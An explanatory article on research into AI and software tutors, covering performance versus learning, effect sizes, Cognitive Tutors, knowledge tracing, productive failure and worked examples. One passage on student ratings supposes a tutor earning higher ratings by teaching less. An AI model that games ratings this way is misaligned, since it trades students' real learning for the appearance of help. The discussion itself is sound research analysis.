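# AI tutors, immediate help and learning: what tutoring research shows

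## What is the difference between doing well with a tutor and learning from it?

A computer tutor is a program that helps a person learn a subject by responding to that person's work. Researchers have built and tested such programs for more than forty years. The early ones used lessons and hints that people wrote by hand. Many recent ones use large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn from very large amounts of text to write their own replies. With both early and recent tutors, help can improve the answers a student hands in without improving what the student can do alone, and sometimes it leaves the student less able to work alone.

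A student solving 3(x − 4) = 2x + 5 multiplies out the bracket as 3x − 4 and gets x = 9, but when she puts 9 back into the equation, the two sides aren't equal. If she types the equation into a chatbot and gets the full solution, ending in x = 17, her homework will be right. But she will know what went wrong only if she compares the chatbot's second line with her own, which she doesn't have to do. If a tutor only asks her which terms the 3 multiplies, she has to work out the −12 herself, and she also gets 17, a few minutes later. With no help, she may find the slip or hand in 9.

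On next week's test, the student has to solve 4(x − 2) = 3x + 7 without a tutor. If she copied the homework solution, she may well write 4x − 2 and get 9 again (the answer is 15). If she worked from the hint, she has already done what the test requires once. If she had no help, the result depends on whether she found her mistake, because otherwise she has only practised it. It is hard to tell these cases apart from the homework marks, since copying the solution and working from the hint both end in the same correct answer.

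Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran an experiment similar to this story, using fractions instead of algebra. They recruited 667 people online and randomly gave about half of them an AI assistant for eleven practice problems. Then they took the assistant away without warning and gave everyone three more problems. People with the assistant solved more of the practice problems, but on the last three they averaged 71%, against 77% for people who had never had it. Within the assistant group, those who said they had mostly asked for answers solved 65% of the last three, those who had asked for hints or clarification 76%, and those who had not used it 89%. People chose how to use the assistant, so these gaps may reflect existing differences among them as much as the effects of how they used it, although their scores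 on an easy pretest did not differ significantly. The final problems also came minutes after practice, not a week later. The hint users only did about as well as the people with no assistant, a weaker result for hints than the algebra story might suggest. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, had earlier found a similar reversal between assisted practice and later unassisted work in Turkish high schools.

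### Performance and learning

Psychologists commonly distinguish "performance" from "learning." Soderstrom and Bjork (2015), in *Learning Versus Performance*, use "performance" for what a teacher can observe during practice or just after it, which goes up and down with circumstances. They reserve "learning" for relatively permanent changes that support remembering and using the material long afterwards. No one can observe learning directly as it happens, so people have to infer it from a later test, and their conclusion can depend on which test they choose.

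Unaided performance is how well a student does later, on a test with no tutor available. A delayed test measures this after days or weeks, long enough for the student to forget whatever was only briefly in mind. Transfer means applying what one has learned to a problem or setting unlike those used in practice. The second equation above, set a week later, is a delayed test. If the question had instead described four tickets at $2 off each and left the student to write 4(x − 2) herself, it would also have tested transfer.

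Practice scores are an unreliable measure of learning. A score earned with help reflects both the student's work and the tutor's, and a good enough tutor can do nearly all of the work. Practice scores mislead even when nobody supplies an answer. Soderstrom and Bjork review experiments in which students either reread a passage or tried to recall it. The rereaders remembered more after five minutes, but the students who had practised recall remembered more after a week. Studies of motor skills offer a closer parallel to tutoring. When a trainer physically guides a learner's movements, the learner often makes fewer errors during training but then retains the skill less well than someone who practised unguided.

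Robert Bjork and Elizabeth Bjork proposed one theory of these reversals in 1992. It distinguishes retrieval strength, which is how easily a person can recall something now, from storage strength, which is how well it is embedded among the other things the person knows. Performance depends on retrieval strength, while lasting learning depends on storage strength. In their theory, practice adds less storage strength when the material is already more accessible. If so, a solution on the screen is close to the worst case, because the student can read it without retrieving anything. This is an inference from the theory, and a student who studies the solution closely may still learn from it.

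Large-scale classroom data show the same gap. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) studied more than 6,000 middle-school students in Tennessee who were practising mathematics on a computer. They required some students to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on, a common rule for deciding that someone has mastered a topic. The rule raised the share of students who got three in a row on the first exercise by 28.7 percentage points, but by itself it produced no clear gain on a test about a week later.

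Scores earned with help can also understate learning. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had 211 undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it, some with access to AI tools and some without. The two groups' essays differed little in quality while the AI was available. Yet the students who had been allowed AI scored higher on a knowledge test that everyone took without it, kept about three quarters of that advantage a week later, and then wrote unaided essays that were better in style and relevance. So the result of the fraction experiment shouldn't be generalized to all AI help. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of logic puzzles, suggests a possible reason for the difference. It distinguishes how often and when people ask for AI help from how much independent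 effort they keep up while help is available, and treats reliance as not necessarily harmful.

### The standard deviation as a unit

Studies of tutoring use different tests, so a gain of five marks in one cannot be set beside a gain of five marks in another. Researchers therefore divide the difference between two groups' average scores by the standard deviation (SD), the usual spread of scores in a group:

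effect in SD = (average with the programme − average without it) ÷ SD

Contractor and Reyes report their result in both percentage points and standard deviations (SD). Students without AI averaged 56.3% on the first knowledge test, and access to AI added 6.7 percentage points, or 0.27 SD, so the SD on that test must have been about 25 points. If the scores had been closer together, with an SD of 10 points, the same 6.7 points would have been an effect of 0.67 SD, because it would have moved a student ahead of many more classmates.

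Converting an effect size to a percentile makes it easier to picture. Suppose scores follow a bell curve and a programme raises a student's score by 0.3 SD. If she began at the 50th percentile, she would move to about the 62nd percentile of the original group, passing about twelve people in a hundred. An effect of 0.1 SD would take her to about the 54th percentile, and 1 SD to about the 84th. Interpreting an effect size also requires knowing what the test contained, because a programme can have a large effect on questions that closely resemble its own exercises and a small one on an examination that someone else wrote.

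### Two kinds of tutor

An intelligent tutoring system is software that follows a student's work step by step and uses a model of what the student knows to choose feedback, hints and practice. With the equation above, it could mark the −4 as wrong as soon as the student entered it. If she asked for help, it could show a general hint about brackets, then more specific ones. It could also lower its estimate of her skill at multiplying out, so that she would get a later problem using that skill. Such systems took a lot of work to build because developers had to write the subject knowledge, teaching moves and feedback rules by hand.

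A language-model tutor uses a large language model to write its replies. It may be a general chatbot that a student opens for homework, or one that a developer has prompted or trained to teach, such as Khan Academy's Khanmigo. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer can now make a fluent tutor with a single prompt. Such a tutor can respond to almost anything a student types, including mistakes that no designer foresaw, but it often lacks the explicit record of the learner that older systems kept. Of 88 studies that Adak and colleagues examined, 20 included such a record. Only 10 of the 88 measured human learning directly, and one tested transfer or delayed retention by their strict criterion. Many of the others never set out to show learning, but the evidence on lasting learning is still thin.

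### How preference training makes an assistant helpful

In its first round of training, a language model learns to continue text. If you then ask it to solve an equation, it may solve it, or it may produce a page of further equations, as a textbook would. Developers turn the model into an assistant partly through preference training, which trains it towards the responses that human or AI raters prefer. A rater reads a request with two or more candidate replies and marks the best one. Developers commonly collect many of these judgements, train a second model to predict them, and then adjust the assistant so that the second model scores its replies higher.

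Training an assistant on raters' judgements works very well for most of what people ask of it, but those judgements don't measure learning. For example, a rater might see a request to solve 3(x − 4) = 2x + 5 and two replies, one giving a clear and correct solution and the other asking which terms the 3 multiplies. The first does what was asked. The second looks evasive, and it would be if the person asking were an engineer checking a calculation. The rater can't see whether a student copied the solution or studied it, or how the student does on next week's test. Because the rater judges the replies before any learning could have happened, the training data contains no information about it. Training on problems with checkable answers also favours giving the solution. Adak and colleagues note that a model rewarded for being correct will usually just give the student the full answer. Liu and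 colleagues describe current assistants as short-term collaborators for much the same reason.

If a developer instructed raters to prefer hints, the assistant's behaviour would change, possibly for the better, but the raters would still be judging whether a reply looks like good teaching. Adak and colleagues separate ratings of teaching quality from measured learning gains because a reply can be rated highly without affecting how much a student learns. Some researchers have instead tried to include estimates of a student's later success in the training signal.

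### What students can tell about their own learning

Students' own ratings are a poor guide to how much they learned, because people judge this largely by how smoothly the work is going.

The best-known demonstration comes from physics classes at Harvard. Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, randomly divided students between two rooms for two class meetings. In one room, students tried each problem in small groups before the instructor explained the solution. In the other, an experienced lecturer explained the same solutions from the start, using the same handouts and slides. The groups swapped methods for the second meeting, which covered a new topic, so all 149 students experienced both. According to Deslauriers (2020), in *Are students learning as much as they think they are?*, the active class spent about five minutes attempting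 a problem and five hearing the explanation, while the lecture class heard ten minutes of polished explanation.

Students in the active classes scored 0.46 SD higher on a twelve-question test but rated their own learning 0.56 SD lower. By the bell-curve arithmetic above, an average student from an active class would be at about the 68th percentile of the lecture class on the test, and about the 29th for how much she felt she had learned. Deslauriers and colleagues attribute the mismatch partly to the extra effort of active work, which students took as a sign that they were learning badly, and partly to the ease of following a fluent explanation. In *Perceiving effort as poor learning*, Kirk-Johnson and colleagues (2019) proposed that this misreading of effort shapes how learners choose study methods. Students took the physics test at the end of each class, so it shows that their scores differed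 from their sense of learning, but not how much they retained.

Students can learn more and also feel that they have learned more. Boedeker, Schlingmann and colleagues (2024), in *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, repeated the design with 146 medical students. The active sessions raised test scores by 0.27 SD and the feeling of learning by 0.56 SD. These students already knew team-based classes from their first year, and they spent only a minute or two on each question before hearing the answer. Either fact might explain why the effort did not put them off, but the experiment did not test this. *Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction* analyses a survey with the same pattern as the Harvard study. In courses with much group activity, 67.5% of students felt they had learned a great deal, against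 77% in courses with little. This is an association between the type of course and students' sense of learning, and it does not show how much either group actually learned.

Laboratory experiments suggest how people misjudge their own learning. In one experiment that Soderstrom and Bjork describe, people studied pairs of words and predicted how many they would recall. They predicted the same number whether the test was immediate, a day later or a week later, but actual recall fell steeply with the delay. In another, people expected to remember best the answers that had come to them fastest, but they remembered the slower ones better. Even taking a test may not correct such misjudgements. People who learned to recognise painters' styles did better when different painters' works were mixed together than when they saw each painter's work in one block, but after the test most of them still said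 that the blocks had taught them more.

There is also some evidence, from research on AI use, that students' reports carry some information. Contractor and Reyes asked their students to estimate how much AI had changed their test scores, or would have changed them. Students who had been allowed to use AI came close to the measured effect, while those who had not overestimated it. Training a tutor on students' reports is still risky, because when a smooth explanation feels more helpful than it is, the tutor could get higher ratings by teaching less.

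The student with the equation asked for x, but very likely she wants to pass the test or be able to do algebra, and the number 17 alone won't help her do either. Someone else may type the same words and want only the number, and on another evening she may already understand the method and want to check one line. This makes it hard to decide what a tutor should optimise when a student's request differs from her goal. If the tutor always does what she asks, she will sometimes not learn. To serve her goal instead, it has to guess what the goal is and sometimes decline to give her what she has plainly asked for.

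## How did tutoring software work before language models, and did it teach?

Developers of early tutoring software could list the skills of an algebra course in advance and build the program around them. Schools had already decided what their students should learn, so the developers did not have to guess a student's goal from her request. The best-documented of these systems are the Cognitive Tutors, which John Anderson's group at Carnegie Mellon University began building in 1983 and Carnegie Learning later developed for schools.

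### Following each step

Anderson, Corbett and colleagues (1995), in *Cognitive Tutors*, describe the theory behind these programs. It separates facts that a person can state, such as the rule for multiplying out a bracket, from the skill of using them. A student can pick up the fact from a teacher or a book, but in the theory she acquires the skill only by solving problems. The theory represents a skill as a large set of production rules, each of which pairs a goal and a situation with an action. For the equation 3(x − 4) = 2x + 5, one rule might be:

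IF the goal is to solve for x and a number multiplies a bracket,
THEN multiply every term inside the bracket by that number.

The program has enough rules to solve each problem it gives in the ways its developers expect students to solve it. It also has "buggy" rules, which reproduce common mistakes. A buggy version of the rule above multiplies only the first term.

Model tracing means matching each thing the student does to one of these rules. When she enters a line, the program compares it with the lines its rules could produce from the current state of the problem. If she enters 3x − 12, she is on a correct path and the tutor lets her continue without comment. If she enters 3x − 4, the buggy rule fits, so the tutor can immediately explain that the 3 has to multiply the −4 as well. If she enters something that fits no rule, the tutor can mark it wrong but cannot explain why. The group's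 first programming tutor, for LISP, also supplied the next step when a student seemed to be floundering, defined as making the same type of error three times or making two errors the program did not recognise.

Anderson and colleagues say immediate feedback was their most controversial design principle, and their reasons for it changed. They first thought that learners build a new rule from their memory of the steps that led to it, so a long detour before the correction would interfere. In a later version of the theory, learners build rules from the finished solution, so it no longer matters how long the correction took. They kept immediate feedback mostly for practical reasons. It reduces the time students spend stuck in an error and makes their work easier for the program to interpret.

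A student who doesn't know what to do next can ask for a hint. As LearnLab's *Hint sequence* explains, the first hint comes with a button for more, and each click usually brings a more specific one. On the bracket step, the first might draw her attention to the 3, the second might point out that it multiplies both terms, and the last, called the bottom-out hint, might tell her to enter 3x − 12. She can click through to the bottom-out hint without reading the earlier ones.

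### Estimating what the student knows

When she finishes a problem, the tutor has to choose the next. Corbett and Anderson (1994), in *Knowledge tracing*, set out the method that most later systems borrowed or adapted, now called Bayesian knowledge tracing. For each skill, the tutor keeps a running estimate, P(L), of the probability that the student has learned it. The estimate depends on four numbers:

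- the starting value of P(L), before she has tried the skill
- T, the chance that she learns the skill at any one opportunity to use it
- S, the chance of a slip, meaning that she knows the skill but gets the step wrong
- G, the chance of a guess, meaning that she gets the step right without knowing the skill

After a correct first attempt, the tutor applies Bayes' rule:

P(L | correct) = P(L)(1 − S) ÷ [P(L)(1 − S) + (1 − P(L))G]

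After an error or a request for a hint, it uses the chances of failure instead:

P(L | error or hint) = P(L)S ÷ [P(L)S + (1 − P(L))(1 − G)]

In both cases it then allows for the possibility that she learned something from the step itself:

new P(L) = P(L | evidence) + (1 − P(L | evidence))T

Suppose P(L) for multiplying out a bracket starts at 0.30, with T = 0.10, S = 0.10 and G = 0.20. If the student gets the step right first time, the first equation gives 0.27 ÷ (0.27 + 0.14), or about 0.66, and the allowance for learning raises this to 0.69. If she makes an error or asks for a hint, the second equation gives 0.03 ÷ (0.03 + 0.56), or about 0.05, which the same allowance raises to 0.15.

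The tutor keeps setting problems that need the skill until the estimate passes a threshold, commonly 0.95. With these numbers, if she gets three problems in a row right on the first attempt, the estimate rises to 0.69, 0.92 and then 0.98, and she moves on. If she makes an error on the first problem and gets the next three right, the estimates are 0.15, 0.49, 0.83 and 0.96, so she needs four problems instead of three.

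In the usual version, as *KT Learning Lab 1* notes, only the first attempt at a step counts, and asking for help counts as getting it wrong. Almost anyone can type 3x − 12 after a bottom-out hint, so a correct entry at that point is little evidence that a student can multiply out a bracket. If the tutor gave full credit for it, a student who clicked through to the last hint on three problems in a row would reach 0.98 and move on, having only copied. This is a reason to ignore the entry, which would leave her at 0.30 before any allowance for learning. The rule goes further and marks her down, on the assumption that a student who could do the step would seldom ask for help. A student who was only checking therefore gets some practice she didn't need.

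The estimate has weaknesses as a measure of learning. T is 0.10 whether she worked the step out herself or copied it, so the basic model can't account for one kind of help teaching more than another. The standard model also assumes that students never forget a skill they have learned, which *pyBKT* (2021) writes as a forgetting probability of zero. So a student can "master" multiplying out on Monday and fail the same kind of question on a test the following week, with no change in the tutor's estimate.

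### The first classroom results

In 1984 Anderson's group taught a short LISP course in which students did the same exercises either with the tutor or in an ordinary programming environment. The students with the tutor took 30% less time and scored one standard deviation higher on the final test. In a later laboratory comparison, students with the tutor finished 64% faster and scored 30% higher. Anderson and colleagues attribute the higher scores to the fact that students without the tutor never got some of the exercises to work. They suggest that these students might have scored just as well with enough time, which would make speed the tutor's main benefit.

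The geometry tutor went into high-school classes in 1986. It raised scores on an 80-point written proof test by 14 points, more than one standard deviation, for students who had a computer to themselves. For students who shared one, the gain was 4 points, too small to distinguish from no gain. The algebra tutor, a year later, made no difference. It laid out solutions as a structure of boxes, while the test asked for ordinary lines of algebra on paper. Anderson and colleagues think students could not see how the two corresponded, in which case getting better at the boxes would not have helped them with the algebra. They also mention that some students found the algebra easy enough without help and that others often missed class.

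The size of an effect in SD depends partly on the test and the spread of scores, so Anderson and colleagues called such figures "virtually meaningless except to establish the direction of the difference." They preferred to set a level of mastery and compare how long students took to reach it. Nearly all the later evidence is still reported in SD, and their objection is a good reason not to make much of small differences between the averages of different reviews.

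### Bloom's two sigmas

In 1984 the educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom reported that students with a personal tutor scored two standard deviations (two sigma) above students in ordinary classes, enough to take an average student to the 98th percentile. He called the search for group teaching that worked as well the "two-sigma problem." In their 1997 handbook chapter *Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, Corbett, Koedinger and Anderson cite the figure in explaining why researchers modeled tutoring software on human tutors.

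Bloom relied on two dissertations by his own students, and neither tested tutoring by itself. The tutored students also followed mastery learning, in which a student must pass a test on one unit before starting the next. Kulik and Fletcher (2016), in *Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, point out that a second group had mastery learning without tutors and scored 1.2 SD above the ordinary classes, so the tutors added only 0.8. Olney, D’Mello and colleagues (2025), in *Efficacy of a Computer Tutor that Models Expert Human Tutors*, attribute 1.06 to mastery learning and 0.85 to tutoring. They add that the tutored students had to reach 90% on the unit tests and the mastery-only group only 80%, although later research on mastery learning suggests that this difference matters little. Both calculations assume that the effects of mastery learning and tutoring add together, which might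 not be true.

An effect of 0.8 SD would still be large. But the tutors were undergraduates, and in one of the dissertations they had a week's training, so the result is weak evidence of what expert tutors can do. The 0.8 figure is also well above what other studies of human tutoring have found. Kulik and Fletcher give a median of 0.40 SD across five meta-analyses (studies that combine the results of many others). *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) puts the average in randomised evaluations at about 0.3 SD. A range of 0.3 to 0.4 SD is therefore a more sensible standard for tutoring software than 2 SD.

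### Comparing people and programs

VanLehn (2012) describes a common belief that tutoring works better the more often the tutor and student interact. Kurt VanLehn had tested this belief in a 2011 review that sorted tutors by how closely they follow the student's work. With an answer-based tutor, a student solves the problem on paper and types in the result. A step-based tutor, such as the Cognitive Tutors, responds to each line, and a substep-based tutor also asks about the reasoning behind a line. LearnLab's *Interaction plateau* describes three ways a student could get help with physics homework. She could talk to a human tutor who sees her screen, use a step-based program called Andes, or enter her final answers into WebAssign, which checks them and may give a hint.

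The University of Pennsylvania's *Intelligent Tutoring Systems* reports that, in VanLehn's review, human tutors raised scores by 0.79 SD, step-based tutors by 0.76 and answer-based tutors by 0.31. Following a student's steps seemed to matter a great deal, and replacing the program with a person seemed to add almost nothing. However, the human figure comes from only ten studies, one of which is a dissertation that Bloom used. Kulik and Fletcher report that the median falls to 0.68 without that dissertation.

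In VanLehn's review, substep-based tutors raised scores by only 0.40 SD, although they are more sophisticated than step-based tutors. Kulik and Fletcher attribute this to the comparison groups. In several of the substep studies, the students without a tutor read text taken from the tutor's own explanations or watched recordings of other students' sessions, so they got most of the tutor's content without the interaction. In six such reports, the tutor's average advantage was 0.18 SD. In studies that used conventional teaching for comparison, Kulik and Fletcher found about the same effect for both kinds of tutor, 0.60 SD for step-based and 0.63 SD for substep-based. This suggests that a good part of what students gain from a tutor may come from its explanations, which they could also have read.

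How much tutoring software appears to help depends heavily on what it is compared with. According to Kulik and Fletcher's summary, a review of college tutoring systems by Steenbergen-Hu and Cooper found that students with the software scored 0.86 SD higher than students who had no teaching on the topic and 0.37 SD higher than students in conventional classes, but 0.25 SD lower than students with human tutors.

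### What the tests contained

Kulik and Fletcher began with about 550 reports and kept the 50 evaluations that met their standards, which included a conventionally taught comparison group and no major technical failures. Students who used the software did better in 46 of the 50. The median gain was 0.66 standard deviations, which moves a student from the 50th percentile to the 75th.

The gain depended heavily on the type of test. It averaged 0.73 SD in the 38 evaluations that used tests written locally to fit the course, but 0.13 SD in the nine that used standardised tests, such as state examinations. Evaluations with standardised tests also tended to be larger and to concern school mathematics, so the type of test may not account for the whole difference. But the same pattern appears within single studies. In a 1997 evaluation of an early algebra tutor in schools, the software raised scores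 by 0.99 SD on problem-solving tests written to match the course and by 0.36 SD on standardised multiple-choice tests.

Kulik and Fletcher, who want evaluators to use both kinds of test, argue that the software taught the problem solving it was meant to teach and did no harm on tests of something else. That is a fair defence, and they had already excluded studies whose tests reused the tutor's own exercises. But schools usually buy an algebra program hoping their students will do better on whatever algebra test they take next, so 0.13 is the more relevant figure for them. The gap between the two figures also resembles, in a milder form, the failure of transfer in the 1987 algebra tutor.

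The measured effect of human tutoring also depends on the kind of test. Olney and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which children who tutored other children produced gains of 0.84 SD on researchers' own tests and 0.27 on standardised ones. Both gains are larger than those from software on the same kind of test. Kulik and Fletcher had concluded that software outperforms typical human tutoring, because its effect was 0.66 and that of human tutoring was 0.40, but that comparison mixes the two kinds of test. Olney and colleagues think human tutors may do better than software when the test is the same, but that only direct comparisons can settle it.

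The researchers ran their own study of Guru, a biology tutor that holds a typed conversation with the student. Over nine weeks in 2011, 34 tenth-graders alternated between Guru and human tutors who knew biology well but were not expert tutors. Right after a session, students scored 0.71 SD higher on topics covered with Guru, and 0.66 SD higher on topics covered with a human tutor, than on topics they had met only in class. On a test one to two weeks later, these gains had fallen by about half, to 0.36 and 0.39, and those from human tutoring had lasted no better than those from Guru. Tutoring gave students about 35 extra minutes on the topic per session, so some of the gain could have come from any further study. Students had also already seen half the questions on the later test.

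### Cognitive Tutor in 147 schools

The largest trial of a Cognitive Tutor, by John Pane and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, was also one of the most demanding. It covered 73 high schools and 74 middle schools in seven US states. The researchers matched similar schools and randomly assigned some to the Cognitive Tutor Algebra I course, while the rest kept their existing algebra courses. The Cognitive Tutor schools got a textbook and software, and their classes were meant to spend three days a week on classroom teaching and two on the computer. Each school took part for two years, with a new group of students in the second. The researchers used a published algebra test that neither they nor the developers had written, and gave schools only the support they would have had outside a study.

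In the first year the course had no clear effect (Kulik and Fletcher give the difference as −0.06 SD). In the second year, high-school students with the software scored about 0.20 SD higher, which would move an average student to the 58th percentile. IES's *Effectiveness of Cognitive Tutor Algebra One Implemented at Scale*, a summary from the US government institute that funded the trial, reports a similar estimate for middle schools, but the sample was smaller and the estimate was not statistically significant. IES calls the high-school result significant, but the What Works Clearinghouse's *Effectiveness of Cognitive Tutor Algebra I at Scale* (2026), a government review of the same trial, rates neither year's difference as significant. A modest gain in the second year still seems the most likely reading.

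More practice does not explain why the effect appeared only in the second year. In *Mastery Learning in Practice*, Israni, Sales and Pane (2018) examined the software's logs from 18 of the high schools and found that the median student used it for 33.5 hours in the first year and only 23.8 in the second. Schools did not follow the mastery method more strictly either. Teachers can move students to a new section before the software marks the old one as mastered, and they did this much more often in the second year. Israni and colleagues estimate that moving students early probably lowered their scores, although the effect varied widely between classrooms and teachers did not choose those students at random.

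Teachers' experience is a more promising explanation. Anderson and colleagues had already reported that teachers need about a year to get comfortable with a tutor. Kulik and Fletcher note that in an early study of a geometry tutor, students whose teacher knew the system gained 0.96 SD, while students whose teachers were new to it did 0.23 SD worse than the comparison group. The experienced teacher helped individual students while the rest worked at the computers, and the teachers new to the system marked papers. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is weak because the study had only three teachers and didn't assign them at random.

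The second-year effect of 0.20 SD is at the top of the 0.05 to 0.20 SD range that Oreopoulos and Low give for mathematics practice software. It is smaller than the 0.3 SD they give for human tutoring, but it isn't trivial for a program that a whole school can use at once. They argue that the effects have usually been limited by how much students use the software, and use tends to be low when a school only makes it available.

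### Questions nobody had written an answer to

A Cognitive Tutor could fill in its prepared messages with numbers from the student's problem, but it could not write new messages. A student solving 3(x − 4) = 2x + 5 might ask why she can't get rid of the −4 by first adding 4 to both sides. A teacher could ask her to try it with x = 10, where the left side becomes 3 × 6 + 4, or 22, rather than the 30 she expects from 3x. The tutor could only show her a prepared message, such as the next hint about the bracket, whether or not it addressed her question.

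Typed conversation only partly removed this limit. Guru could respond to remarks such as "I don't understand" and to requests to repeat something, and it checked a student's answers by comparing their words with an expected answer. This method works well when the tutor asks the questions, but it is much less useful when the student asks one the designers had not foreseen.

It is unclear how much less students learned as a result. Human tutors can answer such questions, yet in VanLehn's review they did barely better than step-based programs, and in the biology trial they did about as well as Guru. Perhaps students seldom ask them, or perhaps the tests mostly covered material the designers had planned to teach, for which prepared explanations were good enough.

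## When does help teach, and when does struggling alone teach more?

After marking the line 3x − 4 wrong, a tutor could explain the bracket straight away or leave the student to look for the mistake. In 2007 Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven, who both worked on the Cognitive Tutors, called this choice the assistance dilemma. LearnLab's *Assistance dilemma*, a short summary of their argument, describes drawbacks to both options. With little help, students have to build knowledge for themselves, but they may flounder and waste time. A lot of help gives them information they would not have produced alone, but they may pay less attention to it and soon forget it.

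Koedinger and Aleven think the best amount of help depends on what the student already knows and what she is trying to learn, and that researchers have to work it out separately for each kind of help. They did not expect either side of the long argument between direct teaching and discovery learning to turn out right.

### Desirable difficulties

Robert Bjork called conditions that slow people down during practice but improve what they remember later "desirable difficulties". The best-known example is retrieval practice, in which people recall a passage instead of rereading it. Another is leaving a gap before practising something again.

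A difficulty is only desirable if the learner can overcome it. If a student waits too long before practising a French word again, she won't recall it, and she will learn much less from the attempt unless someone then tells her the word. Koedinger, writing for the OECD, notes that spaced practice is often better than massed practice for long-term retention, but that massed practice is better in some circumstances.

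Withholding the rule for working with brackets gives a student good practice if she learned it last month, because she has to retrieve it from memory, but not if nobody ever taught it to her.

### Productive failure

Manu Kapur, a learning scientist at ETH Zurich, argues that struggle can help even students who have had no lesson on the material. Researchers call effort on a problem the student cannot yet solve "productive struggle" when it improves later learning. Kapur's method, productive failure, is designed to produce this kind of struggle. Students first try a problem that needs a concept they haven't met, and a teacher then explains the concept. Most students fail at the problem, as Kapur expects.

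Kapur (2012), in *Productive failure in learning the concept of variance*, tried this with 133 ninth-graders in Singapore who had never studied the standard deviation. Kapur and Roll (2023), in *Productive Failure*, reproduce the problem he set. It lists the goals that three footballers scored in each of twenty seasons and asks for a formula showing which player is the most consistent. All three average 14 goals a season, and all three range from 9 to 19, so neither the average nor the range can separate them. Students have to look at how the scores are spread in between. (The standard deviations are about 2.6, 2.4 and 3.4.)

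The productive-failure students worked on the football problem for forty minutes without help. Each group produced about six approaches, but none found the standard formula or another that worked. Their teacher then compared the approaches, explained the standard solution and set practice problems. The same teacher taught the other classes in the usual order, with worked examples first and the football problem afterwards. Both sets of classes had four 50-minute periods. On a test the next day, the productive-failure students did better on questions about why the formula has the form it does and on unfamiliar problems that required adapting it. They were about as good as the others at calculating with it.

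Kapur assigned whole classes to each method, so some of the difference may have come from the classes rather than the methods. *Productive Failure in Learning Math* reports the same pattern in two randomised studies, which makes this less of a worry.

Kapur and Roll also summarise a 2021 meta-analysis by Sinha and Kapur, which covers 166 comparisons between trying problems first and having the lesson first. Trying first raised scores for conceptual understanding and transfer by 0.36 SD (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.51), which would move an average student to about the 64th percentile. Trying first made no clear difference to procedural skill. The results slightly favoured having the lesson first among second- to fifth-graders and for general skills such as designing a fair experiment.

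The effect rose to as much as 0.58 SD in lessons that followed Kapur's design closely, for example by having the teacher build on students' own solutions. But the lessons that followed it most closely were mostly tested in classroom studies without random assignment, where the two groups often differed in more than the order of teaching. Sinha and Kapur also searched for studies among articles that cite Kapur's work, which could have missed some with less favourable results. For these reasons, I would be cautious about the higher figure, and 0.36 is the better guide.

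Kapur and Roll recommend withholding help only on problems that let students make some progress, try several approaches and see for themselves when one gives a silly result. They suggest using this method for three to five big ideas a semester, and say it works no better than direct teaching for manipulating algebraic variables. Multiplying out a bracket is one example.

### Worked examples

A worked example is a problem with its full solution written out. In 1985 John Sweller and Graham Cooper gave some students worked algebra examples to study, while others solved the same problems themselves. The students who studied examples spent much less time on the material and later solved similar problems faster and with fewer mistakes, but they had no advantage on problems with a different structure.

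Sweller explained results like these with cognitive load theory, which starts from the fact that people can hold only a few new things in mind at once. A beginner solving 3(x − 4) = 2x + 5 has to remember the goal, search for a legal move and keep track of her place, which leaves little attention for noticing that the 3 multiplies both terms. A worked example removes the search, so she can concentrate on how each line follows from the last.

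Sweller and Cooper's results conflict with Kapur's less than they seem to. Sweller and Cooper measured how quickly and accurately students carried out a procedure, whereas the advantage of productive failure appears on tests of conceptual understanding and transfer.

If examples help by sparing beginners the search for a method, they should stop helping once a student knows what to do. A student who can already multiply out a bracket, for example, has more to read but learns nothing new from an explanation of how to do it. Researchers call this the expertise reversal effect. A teaching method that helps beginners can lose its advantage, or even do harm, with more experienced learners. Slava Kalyuga and colleagues demonstrated the effect in 2001 with trade apprentices, who learned more from worked examples at first and more from solving problems after further training.

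The best material for students doesn't always depend on how much they already know. McLaren, van Gog and colleagues (2014), in *Exploring the assistance dilemma*, found that it did not when they compared worked examples, examples with errors to find and fix, problems solved with a tutor's help and problems solved without it. Worked examples took the least time and mental effort.

A tutor can also start with complete examples and leave more steps blank as the student improves. In *Generalizing the Assistance Formula*, Pavlik and Koedinger cite research in which students benefited when a tutor adjusted this process to each of them.

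### Wheel-spinning

A tutor that sets problems until a student masters a skill works only if practice eventually leads to mastery. In 2013 Joseph Beck and Yue Gong examined logs from a Cognitive Tutor and from ASSISTments, a free online mathematics system, and found that many students kept practicing without mastering the skill. They called this wheel-spinning, and defined it as not getting three problems in a row right by the tenth problem on a skill. Students who did not master a skill fairly quickly would probably never master it in the tutor.

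These students could ask for hints, but hints don't always address the problem. A student who can't multiply negative numbers will keep getting some bracket problems wrong however many she attempts, and a hint about brackets won't fix that. She needs a lesson on multiplying negative numbers. In Kapur's classes the teacher ended the struggle after forty minutes, but a tutor that stops only at mastery can let it go on indefinitely.

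### Putting numbers on the choice

In 2008 Koedinger and colleagues tried to turn the dilemma into a quantitative model. Pavlik and Koedinger give its general form, which they call the Assistance Formula:

L = [P × Sb + (1 − P) × Fb] ÷ [P × Sc + (1 − P) × Fc]

How much a student learns per minute depends on her chance of succeeding at a practice problem, how much she learns from success and from failure, and what each requires of her, usually time. More help makes success more likely, but she tends to learn less from it because she did less to earn it. Learning therefore rises with help up to a point and then falls. Pavlik and Koedinger had a working model for the gap between practice sessions, where a longer gap makes success less likely but more valuable. They were still developing a model for the balance between examples and problems.

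A simpler calculation, which ignores time, shows how the choice depends on the student. All the values are invented for illustration. Suppose that solving a step alone gives her a 0.20 chance of learning the skill, failing alone gives her 0.02, and working from a hint gives her 0.08. If p is her chance of solving the step alone, withholding the hint is better when

0.20p + 0.02(1 − p) > 0.08

This simplifies to 0.18p > 0.06, so p must be greater than one third. If p is 0.6, working alone gives her a 0.128 chance of learning the skill, which is better than the hint's 0.08. If p is 0.1, working alone gives her only 0.038.

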